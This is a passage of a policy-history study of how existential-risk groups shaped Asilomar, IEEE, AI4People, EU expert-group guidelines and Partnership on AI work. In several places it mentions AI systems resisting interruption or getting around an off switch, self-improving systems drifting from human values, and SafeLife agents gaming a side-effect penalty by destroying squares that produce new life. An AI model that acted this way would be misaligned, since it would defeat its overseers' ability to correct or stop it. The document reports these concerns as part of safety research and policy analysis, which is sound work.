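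The drafts reached policymakers while they still contained the chapter. The Institute (2019), the IEEE's magazine, reported that both drafts had informed the IEEE's work with the European Commission, the OECD and the United Nations. That is good evidence of their reach, but the drafts were long, and an official interested in privacy had little reason to read the pages on superintelligence.

### From 47 principles to five

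In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) condensed 47 principles, drawn from the Asilomar Principles and five other sets, into five. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. They added explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

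The other five sets came from the University of Montreal's forum, the IEEE, a European Commission ethics group, the House of Lords and the Partnership on AI. The project took only the general principles from the IEEE's 2017 draft. The chapter by Bourgon and Mallah's committee was a separate section of the draft, so it was not part of the merger. At Asilomar, FLI had put its long-term concerns into the numbered principles, so a later editor had to consider them.

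Floridi chaired the project, and none of its authors worked for FLI, CSER or FHI. But one author, Francesca Rossi of IBM, had signed the Asilomar Principles and was on FLI's scientific advisory board in 2016. Another, Raja Chatila, chaired the IEEE initiative. Agreement between lists of principles is less impressive when the same people help to write several of them and then merge them.

The principle on recursive self-improvement shrank at each step:

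| Stage | Content on self-improving AI | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, principle 22 | AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly | Apply "strict safety and control measures" |
| AI4People's comparison of the six sets | One of several threats that Asilomar mentions | Nothing specific |
| AI4People's principle of non-maleficence | None | Prevent harm, deliberate or accidental |
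| AI4People's 20 recommendations | None | Audit AI systems; create an EU agency to evaluate AI products and monitor them after release |

That left a general duty to prevent harm, including harm from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines". This duty would cover loss of control, but also a faulty braking system. Floridi and colleagues wrote that their five principles captured the meaning of all 47. This is hard to accept for principle 22, because its point, that one kind of system needs stricter control than the rest, cannot be inferred from "do no harm".

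Other longer-term principles changed meaning in the project's summary. "Capability caution" appeared in the heading of the section on non-maleficence, but the project described it as a need for "caution" around the upper limits of AI, in a passage about avoiding misuse. The original had warned against *assuming* that there were limits, so a reader of the summary could easily mistake the principle for advice to limit AI's abilities. The summary cited Asilomar's "common good" principle as an example of beneficence without mentioning that it had been about superintelligence, and omitted the principle that names existential risk.

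Floridi's low opinion of the subject may have helped keep self-improving AI out of the synthesis, but the method would have accounted for much of the omission without him. The synthesis was built from what several documents had in common, and the other sets of principles contained little about self-improving machines. The project did include some unusual ideas, though. Only the European ethics group had argued for protecting "solidarity", such as social insurance, and the word appears both in a section heading and in a recommendation on sharing the cost of severe AI risks. Someone on the committee presumably cared enough about solidarity to carry it through to the recommendations, and it seems nobody did the same for self-improving AI.

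AI4People's autonomy principle kept one idea useful to the existential-risk organizations, that people should be able to take back any decision they had handed to a machine, as a pilot does by switching off the autopilot. This is close to the IEEE committee's idea of corrigibility, but the IEEE chapter was mainly about systems that might try to stay on, which an autopilot does not do. A regulator who wrote rules from the AI4People text would require an off switch, but might not think to ask whether the system could get around it.

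### Control and reach

This filtering mattered because the merged version spread further in Europe than the originals. The AI HLEG drew on AI4People when it wrote its own guidelines, and AI4People's version included "do no harm" but not the clause on self-improvement. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which had a different history, included a clause on long-term risks.

The IEEE offered a larger audience than Asilomar, and it left Bourgon and Mallah about as free to write their chapter as FLI had been to write its principles. They produced a more useful text, but they could not make the IEEE publish it in the final edition, which left it out. Even if the chapter had been included, the edition carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the IEEE's official position. An organization that joins a large body can therefore write exactly what it wants and still have nothing in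 the version that people cite. FLI, by contrast, could keep its own list online, unchanged, for as long as it liked.

California combined the two advantages to some extent. The legislature had a much wider audience than FLI, and it endorsed the list whole because a resolution of support gives members little reason to rewrite the text. Endorsement was also easy because the list imposed no obligations. A group that wants to preserve particular wording seems safer asking a body to endorse a finished text than offering that wording to a committee drafting its own, though the committee's text may be the one that later becomes law.

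Convening the Asilomar conference also gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a credential it could use elsewhere. Six years later, its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), addressed to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, introduced FLI as the creator of "one of the earliest sets of AI governance tools" before mentioning its role as a civil-society champion in the UN process.

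## The European Union's expert group and the dispute over long-term risk

The IEEE's committee on superintelligence wrote the chapter it wanted, but the IEEE left it out of the final edition. In the AI HLEG, the European Commission's expert group, supporters of a passage on long-term risk had to win over colleagues who thought the subject absurd. The group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and a final version in April 2019. Both contain such a passage, and several people involved in or close to the work have described the argument that took place in between. The AI HLEG is therefore the best-documented test of whether long-term content survives negotiation.

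### The members and their rules

The Commission picked 52 people from 28 countries, 44 per cent of them women. According to Smuha, who coordinated the group, the Commission wanted academics and campaigners to work alongside the companies that would apply the guidelines. Industry was well represented. Klöver and Fanta point out that the members included an AI expert from the software firm SAP and the head of SAP's lobbying association, Digitaleurope, and that the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board.

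Under the group's rules, members would vote only if they could not reach consensus. Consensus applied to the document as a whole, and according to its first page, members did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

The group first met on 28 June 2018. It had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to finish them, while also preparing a second report on policy. It met nine times before adopting the guidelines, which left little time for a dispute that members could not settle quickly.

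Jaan Tallinn's role in the group is unclear. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk mentioned his seat when the guidelines came out, and SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, lists the group among his past positions, but neither describes what he did there. Smuha doesn't attribute views on AGI to any member by name, and Klöver and Fanta don't mention Tallinn. The public accounts don't show whether he argued for the passage, worked on its wording in private or said very little, though it would be surprising if he had opposed it.

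Metzinger was the member known to have fought for the passage. The existential-risk organizations had a seat in the group, but its holder is not known to have achieved anything there.

### Section 5.5 of the draft

The first chapter of the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, ends with five "critical concerns". Four are identifying people without their consent, AI that hides what it is, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, in section 5.5, is "potential longer-term concerns". The group said its members disagreed about the whole list. It added a separate notice to section 5.5, calling the section "highly controversial" and asking the public for specific comments.

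The section is a single paragraph with four notes. Its drafters conceded that all current AI was limited to particular fields and that long-term concerns were speculative. But they argued that some very unlikely developments could do very great harm, and gave three examples:

- *Artificial consciousness*, meaning AI with subjective experience. Such systems might suffer in large numbers and might need rights. The drafters noted that laboratories in France, Japan and the United States had declared that they were trying to build it.
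- *Artificial moral agents*, systems that reach moral judgements on their own and act on them. These could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
- *Recursively self-improving AGI*, which could develop a more powerful successor to itself without supervision.

The note on AGI is the closest the group came to the main worry of the existential-risk organizations. A system that was given the right values might build a more capable system, which might build another. The values could change at any step, and the designers would have no direct control over the later systems. The note says that such a system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had been careful. It adds that this did not yet apply to existing AI, but that research in the area should meet safety conditions.

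Even in the draft, the passage required nothing of developers. It called for resources to reduce ignorance about long-term risks but didn't specify whose resources. Long-term risks appear neither in the ten requirements for trustworthy AI nor in the key guidance at the end of the chapter.

The three examples also fit together poorly. Someone could find AGI plausible but reject the idea of machine consciousness, and the suffering of machines is a different problem from a danger to humanity. Putting them in one paragraph gave opponents more to object to. The choice reflects Metzinger's interests more than those of CSER or FLI. He probably wrote at least part of the section, since he works on consciousness and an unusual phrase in the draft, "epistemic indeterminacy", is also a heading in an article he published in 2025.

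### What remained in April 2019

The final guidelines still have a passage on longer-term concerns, but it is shorter and in a less prominent place.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | End of the first chapter | Among the examples at the end, after the checklist |
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, moral agents and self-improving AGI, in the main text | AGI, artificial consciousness, moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI", in footnote 76 |
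| Why they might be dangerous | Notes on suffering, human responsibility and loss of alignment | No explanation |
| Disagreement | Notice that members had not agreed | Footnote stating that many believe the examples unrealistic |
| What should happen | Keep the concerns in mind and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |

The final text kept the general point about long-term risks but did not explain how an AI system might escape human control. It also dropped self-improvement, the subject of Asilomar's strictest clause, as AI4People's summary of earlier principles had. Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had "disappeared completely", which is inaccurate, since their own article quotes the footnote. Metzinger's complaint that the group had "destroyed" the substance of the guidelines on long-term risks is closer to the truth.

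The footnote lists more examples than the draft did. "Transformative AI" was a common term among existential-risk researchers, and Dafoe used it in GovAI's research agenda. Someone who knew that literature may have suggested it, but the term was widespread enough by 2019 that its use is weak evidence of Tallinn's influence.

Other passages could serve long-term aims without mentioning AGI. The group wrote in the draft that the more autonomy a system has, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. In the final text, it applied the same rule to systems with less human oversight, which is closer to the problem of losing control. Both versions recommend a way to shut a system down safely. After the consultation, the group added advice on conflicts between ethical principles. Where no acceptable trade-off exists, it wrote, work on a system "should not proceed in that form".

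A regulator could apply all of this to a very capable system, but it is hard to credit the existential-risk organizations with it. The draft already included the testing rule and the shutdown mechanism before CSER commented, and Smuha attributes the advice on trade-offs to requests from commenters in general.

### How the examples reached a footnote

The group had asked the public to help settle the argument over section 5.5. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The comments on AGI and moral agents were as divided as the group. Smuha calls this the "most blatant example" of conflicting advice.

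Commenters also disagreed about the draft's tone. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, thought it too negative and warned the group not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". Others found the draft too optimistic.

AGI and moral agents caused more discussion than any other point, and members were still arguing about them in the last hour of their last meeting, on 18 and 19 March. According to Smuha, members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important but disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were such risks. The compromise followed this division by keeping the general statement, which had broad support, in the main text and putting the disputed examples in a footnote with the objection to them.

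Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in, but do not name their source. Metzinger is the only member they cite on long-term risk, so the story may come from his side of the argument. It is consistent with what Floridi had published about AGI.

When a group needs consensus, members willing to leave have an advantage over those who will sign anyway. Two prominent academics leaving just before publication would have embarrassed the Commission. Metzinger or Tallinn could have refused to sign and written a dissent setting out the full case on AGI. That would have preserved the argument, but it might have weakened a document Metzinger considered the best in the world and annoyed colleagues both men still had to write the policy report with.

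The passage could easily have failed even under a voting rule like the one at Asilomar, where FLI required 90 per cent support, because the footnote attributes the objection to "many". If Dignum and Floridi had been the only objectors, it would have met that threshold, with the support of 50 of the 52 members, or 96 per cent. FLI had invited people interested in the long-term future of AI, while the Commission wanted a cross-section of industry, universities and civil society.

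Metzinger also had help from Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician outside the group who has written about existential risk and had commented on the draft in January. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) recalls that he and Metzinger prepared some text towards the end of the process, "albeit unsuccessfully". He doesn't specify which passages, though long-term risk seems a likely subject. Outsiders could evidently propose wording through a sympathetic member, but that member still had to persuade the others.

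### Whether industry removed the passage

In their headline, Klöver and Fanta credit industry with defusing the guidelines. This fits what happened to the "red lines". Ursula Pachl of BEUC told them that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. But they name only two opponents of the passage on long-term risk, Dignum and Floridi, both academics.

Smuha similarly writes that on the most controversial subjects, including AGI, divisions between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". She had run the process and had reason to play down industry's power, while Klöver and Fanta were trying to expose it, so their agreement makes the point more credible.

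Companies also had less reason to oppose section 5.5. A request to study AGI would have cost them nothing and might have brought them some of the research money, whereas a rule against automatic facial recognition would have closed a market that already existed in 2019.

Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics council. This is poor evidence that he was acting for the company, since he had been dismissing AGI in print since at least 2016.

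Academics seem to have led the opposition to the long-term examples, while companies led the opposition to the red lines. Industry members may have helped to cut the passage on long-term risk, but the evidence does not show that they were responsible for its removal. Some probably disliked it for the same reason that the Center for Data Innovation disliked the draft's tone, but they had little need to object if two academics were already threatening to leave.

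Dignum and Floridi worked on AI ethics themselves and were not trying to protect a product. They reportedly thought long-term risk so unsuitable for the guidelines that they would rather leave the group than have their names on a document that included it. An organization that joined expecting resistance only from companies would have prepared for the wrong argument.

### What CSER asked for

Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield did not mention section 5.5 or AGI in their comment for CSER, although the group had specifically asked for views on that section. They wrote mainly about methods for making AI secure, most of them from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In discussing the public debate, they listed the "robot apocalypse" as a story about AI with obvious shortcomings and suggested that "dual-use" might be a more productive description.

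They don't explain the omission. It is consistent with the bridging argument, and they may have thought that arguing for the inclusion of AGI would hurt their credibility. Opinion was so divided that one more comment would probably not have kept the examples in. Still, although the centre was founded to study existential risk, it left others to defend that passage, at least in its written advice.

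Their requests were practical enough to compare with the two texts.

| Request | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety as stand-alone requirements | Two of ten requirements | Merged into one of seven, "technical robustness and safety" |
| Red teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses | "Adversarial test and bounty hunting" | Red teams and rewards for outsiders who find faults |
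| Protection for whistleblowers | Checklist question on whether employees can report problems | Protection for whistleblowers who report legitimate concerns |
| Assessing risks before publishing research | General remark that AI can serve good and bad ends | Checklist question on dual use, with not publishing as one possible precaution |
| Mathematical proof that a system works as intended | Absent from the technical methods | Absent |
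| Monitoring of hardware, talent, code and data | Absent | Absent |

Avin and Belfield argued that robustness and safety each had its own field of research. A robust system copes with errors and attacks, while a safe one doesn't harm its users or surroundings, and they pointed out that nobody would trust a bridge that lacked either. The group merged the two into a single requirement, separate from privacy, fairness and the others. That requirement still covers attacks, fallback plans, accuracy and general safety, so CSER lost little in the merger.

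Red teaming is CSER's clearest success. The draft already suggested adversarial tests, but the final text describes teams that try to break a system, much as Avin and Belfield had described them. The group's final checklist for developers, which the European Commission dates to July 2020, also includes the practice. Whistleblower protection is a similar case. The draft included only a question about whether employees could report a problem, which is of limited use if they could lose their jobs for doing so.

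These changes lend some support to CSER's claim that it had "helped influence" the guidelines, but they don't prove it. Red teams were already common in computer security, and any of several hundred other commenters, or a member of the expert group, could have proposed the same additions. The most likely explanation is that CSER was one of several parties recommending additions that few people opposed.

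Monitoring was the request most relevant to advanced AI, but it was not adopted. Avin and Belfield compared it with the tracking of nuclear material and chemical plants. If developers need large quantities of specialized chips to build a dangerous system, an authority that knows where the chips are can identify who is capable of building one. They suggested only that monitoring might be feasible and appropriate "under certain circumstances". It was also a poor fit for voluntary guidelines addressed to developers, since a company cannot keep track of everyone else's hardware.

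The group left out another of their ideas, that customers should use a powerful system through its provider without getting access to the technical details. The provider can then limit how fast people use the system and ban those who misuse it. Companies later adopted this arrangement for many of their most capable models without the guidelines recommending it, partly for commercial reasons.

### Metzinger's view in 2025

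Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, recalls that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" were still dismissing artificial consciousness when the guidelines came out. He writes of the subject, "Now it is everywhere". He blames both academics and companies for the earlier dismissal, which fits the other accounts better than blaming industry alone.

Metzinger's case for taking it seriously still resembles section 5.5, but now includes a probability estimate. He cites an argument by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that people should consider risks well below 0.1 per cent, and that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is well above that. Like estimates of extinction risk, this one can be criticised for resting on judgement. Metzinger stresses that no theory of consciousness is widely accepted.

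He also connects consciousness with the danger to people, two subjects the draft had treated separately. A conscious system might plan more flexibly, apply what it learned to new situations more quickly and identify with its own goals. He thinks it would be much more dangerous than an unconscious system if those goals conflicted with human ones.

But the risk Metzinger considers most immediate is that people will wrongly believe machines are conscious. He suggests forbidding language models to use the word "I". The group had raised a related worry in another section of the 2018 draft, on covert AI. It warned that people could become attached to machines they took for humans, and cited a paper Metzinger had co-written. Covert AI remained among the critical concerns in the final text, so Metzinger's argument lasted better where it concerned people's reactions to machines they might soon meet.

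Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told an EU budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. The Irish Times (2026) reports that in late 2025 the Commission hired outside researchers, including METR and the American testing company EquiStamp, to build tools for judging the future risks of powerful models. These tools could support the regular assessments that the AI HLEG called for in 2019 without naming anyone to carry them out.

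## Membership of the Partnership on AI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) under its own name in 2017, and FLI joined later. PAI offered a small research institute regular contact with the companies building AI and a chance to work on whatever the members agreed to study. It had no client or deadline, unlike the AI HLEG, which existed to write documents for the European Commission and so gave its members something to bargain over from the start.

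### Who paid and who decided

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced PAI on 28 September 2016. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, reported the news for FLI and quoted Bostrom, who found it "encouraging" that the industry was taking the initiative. Fortune (2016) was more skeptical and saw the partnership as at least partly an attempt to calm public fears about AI.

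Apple had worked with the group from the beginning and joined formally in January 2017. SiliconANGLE reported that Apple could appoint one of its employees to the new board in exchange for its backing. PAI's statement, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), named six directors from the companies and six "independent" ones. The independent directors included people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the MacArthur Foundation, and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who later co-founded Anthropic.

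Amodei was independent of the founding companies, but he sat on the board for OpenAI, which was also building AI, though it was then a non-profit. His seat therefore can't count as a success for FHI or FLI. He had led a 2016 paper on safety problems in machine learning, so at least one director knew the technical side of the subject well. PAI's published record doesn't show what he did on the board.

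On paper, non-profits had some power, although Ochigame's colleague wrote that they had none. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, and Google and DeepMind share one seat. The board approves PAI's overall strategy and every application for membership. Directors do not decide what individual projects conclude, which stops the founding companies from blocking findings that would cost them money but would also have stopped Amodei from insisting on a warning about advanced AI.

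An ordinary partner such as FHI had no seat on the board. It could join working groups and propose projects, but PAI promised only that partners would contribute to its decisions, and said they would "never individually dictate" them. PAI's staff wrote the policy papers. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reports that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to these papers, so outsiders can seldom tell whether FHI contributed to a given one.

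The founding companies initially funded PAI through multi-year grants, and other companies contribute annually. Corporate money goes towards general operating costs, so a company can't fund a specific project because it expects a favorable result, but it can still threaten to withdraw its funding. An earlier PAI governance page also lists six philanthropic funders, including Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor to FHI and GovAI, is not one of them, so the existential-risk organizations had no obvious donor through whom to press their case.

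About five years after the launch, PAI changed its bylaws so that companies other than the founders could hold board seats. The Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* gives a target of 18 directors within three years. When FHI was most active, though, the six founding companies held every company seat.

### Which safety groups joined

FHI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) joined in May 2017. They were among 22 new partners (eight companies and 14 non-profits) that the Partnership on AI announced that month. Stephen Cave, who represented CFI, told the University of Cambridge that he hoped membership would bring "new allies and opportunities".

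The date FLI joined is harder to find. An undated older list from the Partnership on AI includes both FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. FLI's own entry, the Partnership on AI's *Future of Life Institute*, also gives no date. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) prints the full membership as of May 2017, which includes neither group.

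FLI and CHAI are also absent from four later announcements. The Partnership welcomed 18 organizations in August 2018 (Partnership on AI, 2018) and ten more that November (Partnership on AI, 2018). The Partnership's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* lists nine others, including the digital-rights group Access Now. Its *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* reports a further 11, which brought the total to 100. The founders and the members in these announcements come to only about 80, so some 20 organizations must have joined at other times, probably including FLI and CHAI.

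| Organization | Membership of PAI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partner by May 2017, with Amodei on the board from January |
| FHI, including what became GovAI | From May 2017 |
| CFI, a neighbour of the existential-risk organizations | From May 2017 |
| FLI | After May 2017, date unknown |
| CHAI | After May 2017, date unknown |
| CSER | In none of the announcements or the older list |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | In none of the announcements or the older list |

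The older list is incomplete, so CSER's absence from it is weak evidence that CSER was not a member. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked with CFI, so he could attend PAI's meetings even if CSER did not belong. That may be how he came to help the working group on safety-critical AI with its project proposals in early 2019.

### What FHI offered

The Future of Humanity Institute announced that it would concentrate on safety-critical AI, one of the "thematic pillars" into which PAI had divided its subject. It pointed to earlier papers with DeepMind on how to stop a learning system from avoiding or interfering with human attempts to interrupt it, a problem close to the institute's main concern. The Oxford Martin School's *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017) described the planned contribution in general terms, as work on whether people can trust AI tools that replace or support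 human decisions. Neither announcement committed the institute to a particular project.

PAI took another year to set up a working group on the subject. The group first met in May 2018, at Microsoft's offices in San Francisco. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft chaired it, according to PAI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco*. FHI had named the subject as its main interest in PAI but did not chair the group.

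*Safety-Critical AI*, the Partnership on AI members' charter, covers both near-term and long-term safety. It calls near-term safety "urgent" and long-term safety "pressing", and says that more capable systems will have to match the ethics and expectations of the people they affect. It does not mention AGI, extinction or loss of control. A researcher from FHI could read the passage on long-term safety as referring to all three, while one from Microsoft could read it as referring to better medical software.

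This was the easiest case for the bridging strategy. PAI's members avoided the term AGI and were only deciding what to study, so nobody had much reason to object. In the AI HLEG, by contrast, two academics reportedly threatened to resign over a paragraph that named AGI. PAI's members also left open what they would produce. The charter lists benchmarks, contests, recommendations and statements of principle as possibilities, without committing the group to any of them.

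### SafeLife

The clearest technical product was *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a free test environment for reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") learns by trial and error to collect rewards. It came out in December 2019, by which time Eckersley had moved to PAI's staff. He and Wainwright wanted to find out whether an agent could do its job without causing damage that nobody had told it to avoid.

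The Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* uses a robot that fetches coffee to explain the problem of side effects. The robot's owner wants good coffee quickly, but also wants the robot not to step on the cat, rob the grocer or crash the stock market. No designer could list everything the robot should leave alone. Earlier researchers had studied side effects in small, hand-made puzzles, which an agent could solve by memorizing the layout.

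SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical pastime on a grid. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living square with fewer than two or more than three dies. Wainwright and Eckersley added an agent that can move around and create or destroy life in the squares next to it. It earns three points for each living square it adds to a blue target area and one for each unwanted red one it removes. If *V*(*s*) is the value of the board in state *s*, its reward at each step is:

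*R* = *V*(*s* after the step) − *V*(*s* before the step)

The agent therefore loses points if it undoes its own work. The green patterns among the targets are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them, but disturbing them does not affect its score.

To measure the damage, the two researchers compared the board after the agent had acted with what it would have become without the agent. Since parts of some boards change at random, they averaged 1,000 successive states in each case. They then calculated the smallest total penalty for turning one average into the other by moving, adding and removing life. The penalty is tanh(*d*/5) for moving life *d* squares, or about 0.2 for one square and 0.96 for ten, and 1 for adding or removing it. A perfectly safe agent on a board without random change scores zero.

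None of the agents came close. They became good at their tasks within two million steps, and their side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training as they stopped wandering. After that, they became more efficient but no safer. In one task, the agents had to get past two kinds of moving pattern to reach an exit. The yellow pattern would grow back if disturbed and the green one would not, but the agents walked through the green one because it was easier.

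Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple remedy, penalizing agents for every square that differed from its starting state. On boards that didn't change on their own, a moderate penalty reduced the damage, but larger ones made agents so cautious that they never finished. On boards with random growth, the penalty led agents to destroy the squares that produced new life, because that kept the board closer to its starting state.

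This is a small example of the problem of badly chosen objectives that the IEEE's committee on superintelligence had described. SafeLife's agents were far too weak to threaten anyone, but the problem doesn't depend on great power. That makes SafeLife a better argument for studying near-term and long-term safety together than most of the clauses about transparency.

People from the existential-risk circle influenced the design. Wainwright and Eckersley based their measure on a 2018 paper by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which split the task into choosing a baseline and measuring the distance from it. Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI who worked at DeepMind, also tested early versions, as did Rohin Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both then at CHAI. This is more precise evidence of influence than CSER had for its comments on the EU guidelines, because Wainwright and Eckersley name the idea they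 used and the person it came from.

But the influence came from published research and a few helpful colleagues, and PAI's staff could have cited Krakovna's paper even if FLI had never joined. They thanked nobody identified as being from FHI. FHI may have helped in meetings, but the paper contains no evidence that FHI's membership made a difference.

Other researchers took up SafeLife quickly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which calls SafeLife "well-suited" to testing side effects, used it to test a method in which an agent also tries to preserve its ability to pursue one extra goal. Researchers had previously tried this idea only on toy problems. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's damage measurements to train a separate safety agent for use across different tasks. In October 2020 the Partnership on AI added a public ranking of results,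 which its *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* presents as useful for both short-term and long-term safety.

All this research was done on a game, SafeLife, and there is no sign that a company changed or delayed a product because an agent did badly in it.

### Publication norms and the incident database

PAI's work on publication norms concerned when researchers should hold back results that others could misuse. This became a practical question in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. In May 2021 PAI published six recommendations, including that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers and that conferences consider those harms when reviewing submissions.

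FHI and CSER can claim some credit for putting the subject on the agenda, since they raised it in 2018 in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, but OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 probably did more to make it urgent. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also asked authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work, a year before PAI's recommendations came out.

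The AI Incident Database, which PAI announced in November 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, led the work. The database resembles the shared accident records that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had proposed for makers of driverless cars, but aviation has long kept such records, so the resemblance doesn't prove influence. The database depends mainly on public reports, so companies don't have to hand over anything they would rather keep private.

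This useful project, which PAI started, lasted longer than SafeLife, partly because it left PAI. According to *Partnership on AI*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, an independent non-profit took it over in 2022.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now joined in 2019. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. One of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, sat on the AI HLEG, so the organization had experience with a body that included many companies.

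Access Now resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its letter to PAI's leaders, it said that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen PAI change the attitude of member companies. It also found PAI's publications of little use, because members disagreed too much to make strong statements. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technology for mass surveillance. PAI had produced an educational guide to facial recognition without saying whether anyone should use the technology.

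By then, over half of PAI's 100 or more members were non-profits, so the problem was not a shortage of them. An organization that seeks common ground between Amazon, which sold facial recognition, and the ACLU, which campaigned to ban it, will struggle to recommend either selling or banning it. Such disagreement alone would have been enough to produce this result, though a critic could call it ethics washing.

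Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had run programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that companies had already made "incremental choices" because of PAI. She cited Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos), and work on fairness and transparency with companies she would not name. On facial recognition, she said PAI took positions only where it could have the most effect.

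These are modest results for four years, and the contest shows only that two companies took part in an event. Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history. Outside pressure explains those pauses much better than discussion within PAI does.

FHI had weaker reasons to leave. It had asked for collaboration on research, which members could do without agreeing on whether to ban a product, and SafeLife shows that PAI could support such work. But the complaint about company conduct applied equally to safety and surveillance. Lyons's examples came from deepfakes and fairness, and none involved a company changing how it handled a dangerous system. FHI also worked with DeepMind directly, so it didn't need PAI to be heard there.

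FLI's position was closer to Access Now's. It campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, and PAI was unlikely to support one when it would not take a position on facial recognition. FLI had good grounds to leave if it had joined to win public backing for its demands, but it could reasonably stay if it wanted to get to know the people running AI laboratories, as long as PAI's meetings didn't take much time from the campaign.

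Membership in PAI did not stop the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation from supporting bans on facial recognition. Their success came through city councils and state legislatures, however, which gives some support to Access Now's decision to put its effort outside PAI.

### Baidu's entry and exit

Baidu, the search company, joined in October 2018 as PAI's first Chinese member. PAI said that Baidu's AI leaders would take part in its working groups, and Lyons said that any conversation about AI's future without China was "incomplete". Baidu's membership supported the view that shared institutions could make an AI race less likely, but the timing was poor. CNN (2018) noted that technology was central to a trade war between China and the United States, and that China banned some of Baidu's new partners.

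By June 2020 Baidu had let its membership lapse. It cited financial reasons, and Lyons said the company hoped to return in 2021, according to an extract from Wired in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). The newsletter article *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI* gives Wired's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002 per cent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, which lends some support to the experts who blamed worsening relations between the United States and China.

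The pandemic had squeezed budgets, and companies in difficulty do cancel small expenses. But if a sum that size was enough to end Baidu's membership, the company can't have valued it much. Either explanation weakens the race argument, because PAI's only Chinese member left after about 20 months, just as distrust between the two countries made contact more valuable.

Baidu's reasons for leaving were unrelated to those of Access Now, which thought PAI asked too little of companies. The existential-risk organizations did not share Baidu's difficulty, since PAI collects its yearly contributions from companies. But they lost the chance to meet a leading Chinese developer there and would have to work with Chinese institutions through other channels.

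### The safety work up to 2026

PAI returned to the safety of advanced systems after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023 it published draft guidance for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many different products. The guidance, which remains voluntary, is stricter for more capable models and for those that developers make more freely available to the public. It is much closer to FHI's concerns than SafeLife was, and it addresses developers directly.

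The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists a paper on recording the effects of foundation models and work on the code of practice for the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Companies have a stronger reason to follow a code backed by law than a recommendation from an organization they belong to. PAI's contribution to the code could therefore matter more than anything it wrote for its own members in 2020, though contributing to a code does not mean deciding what it contains.

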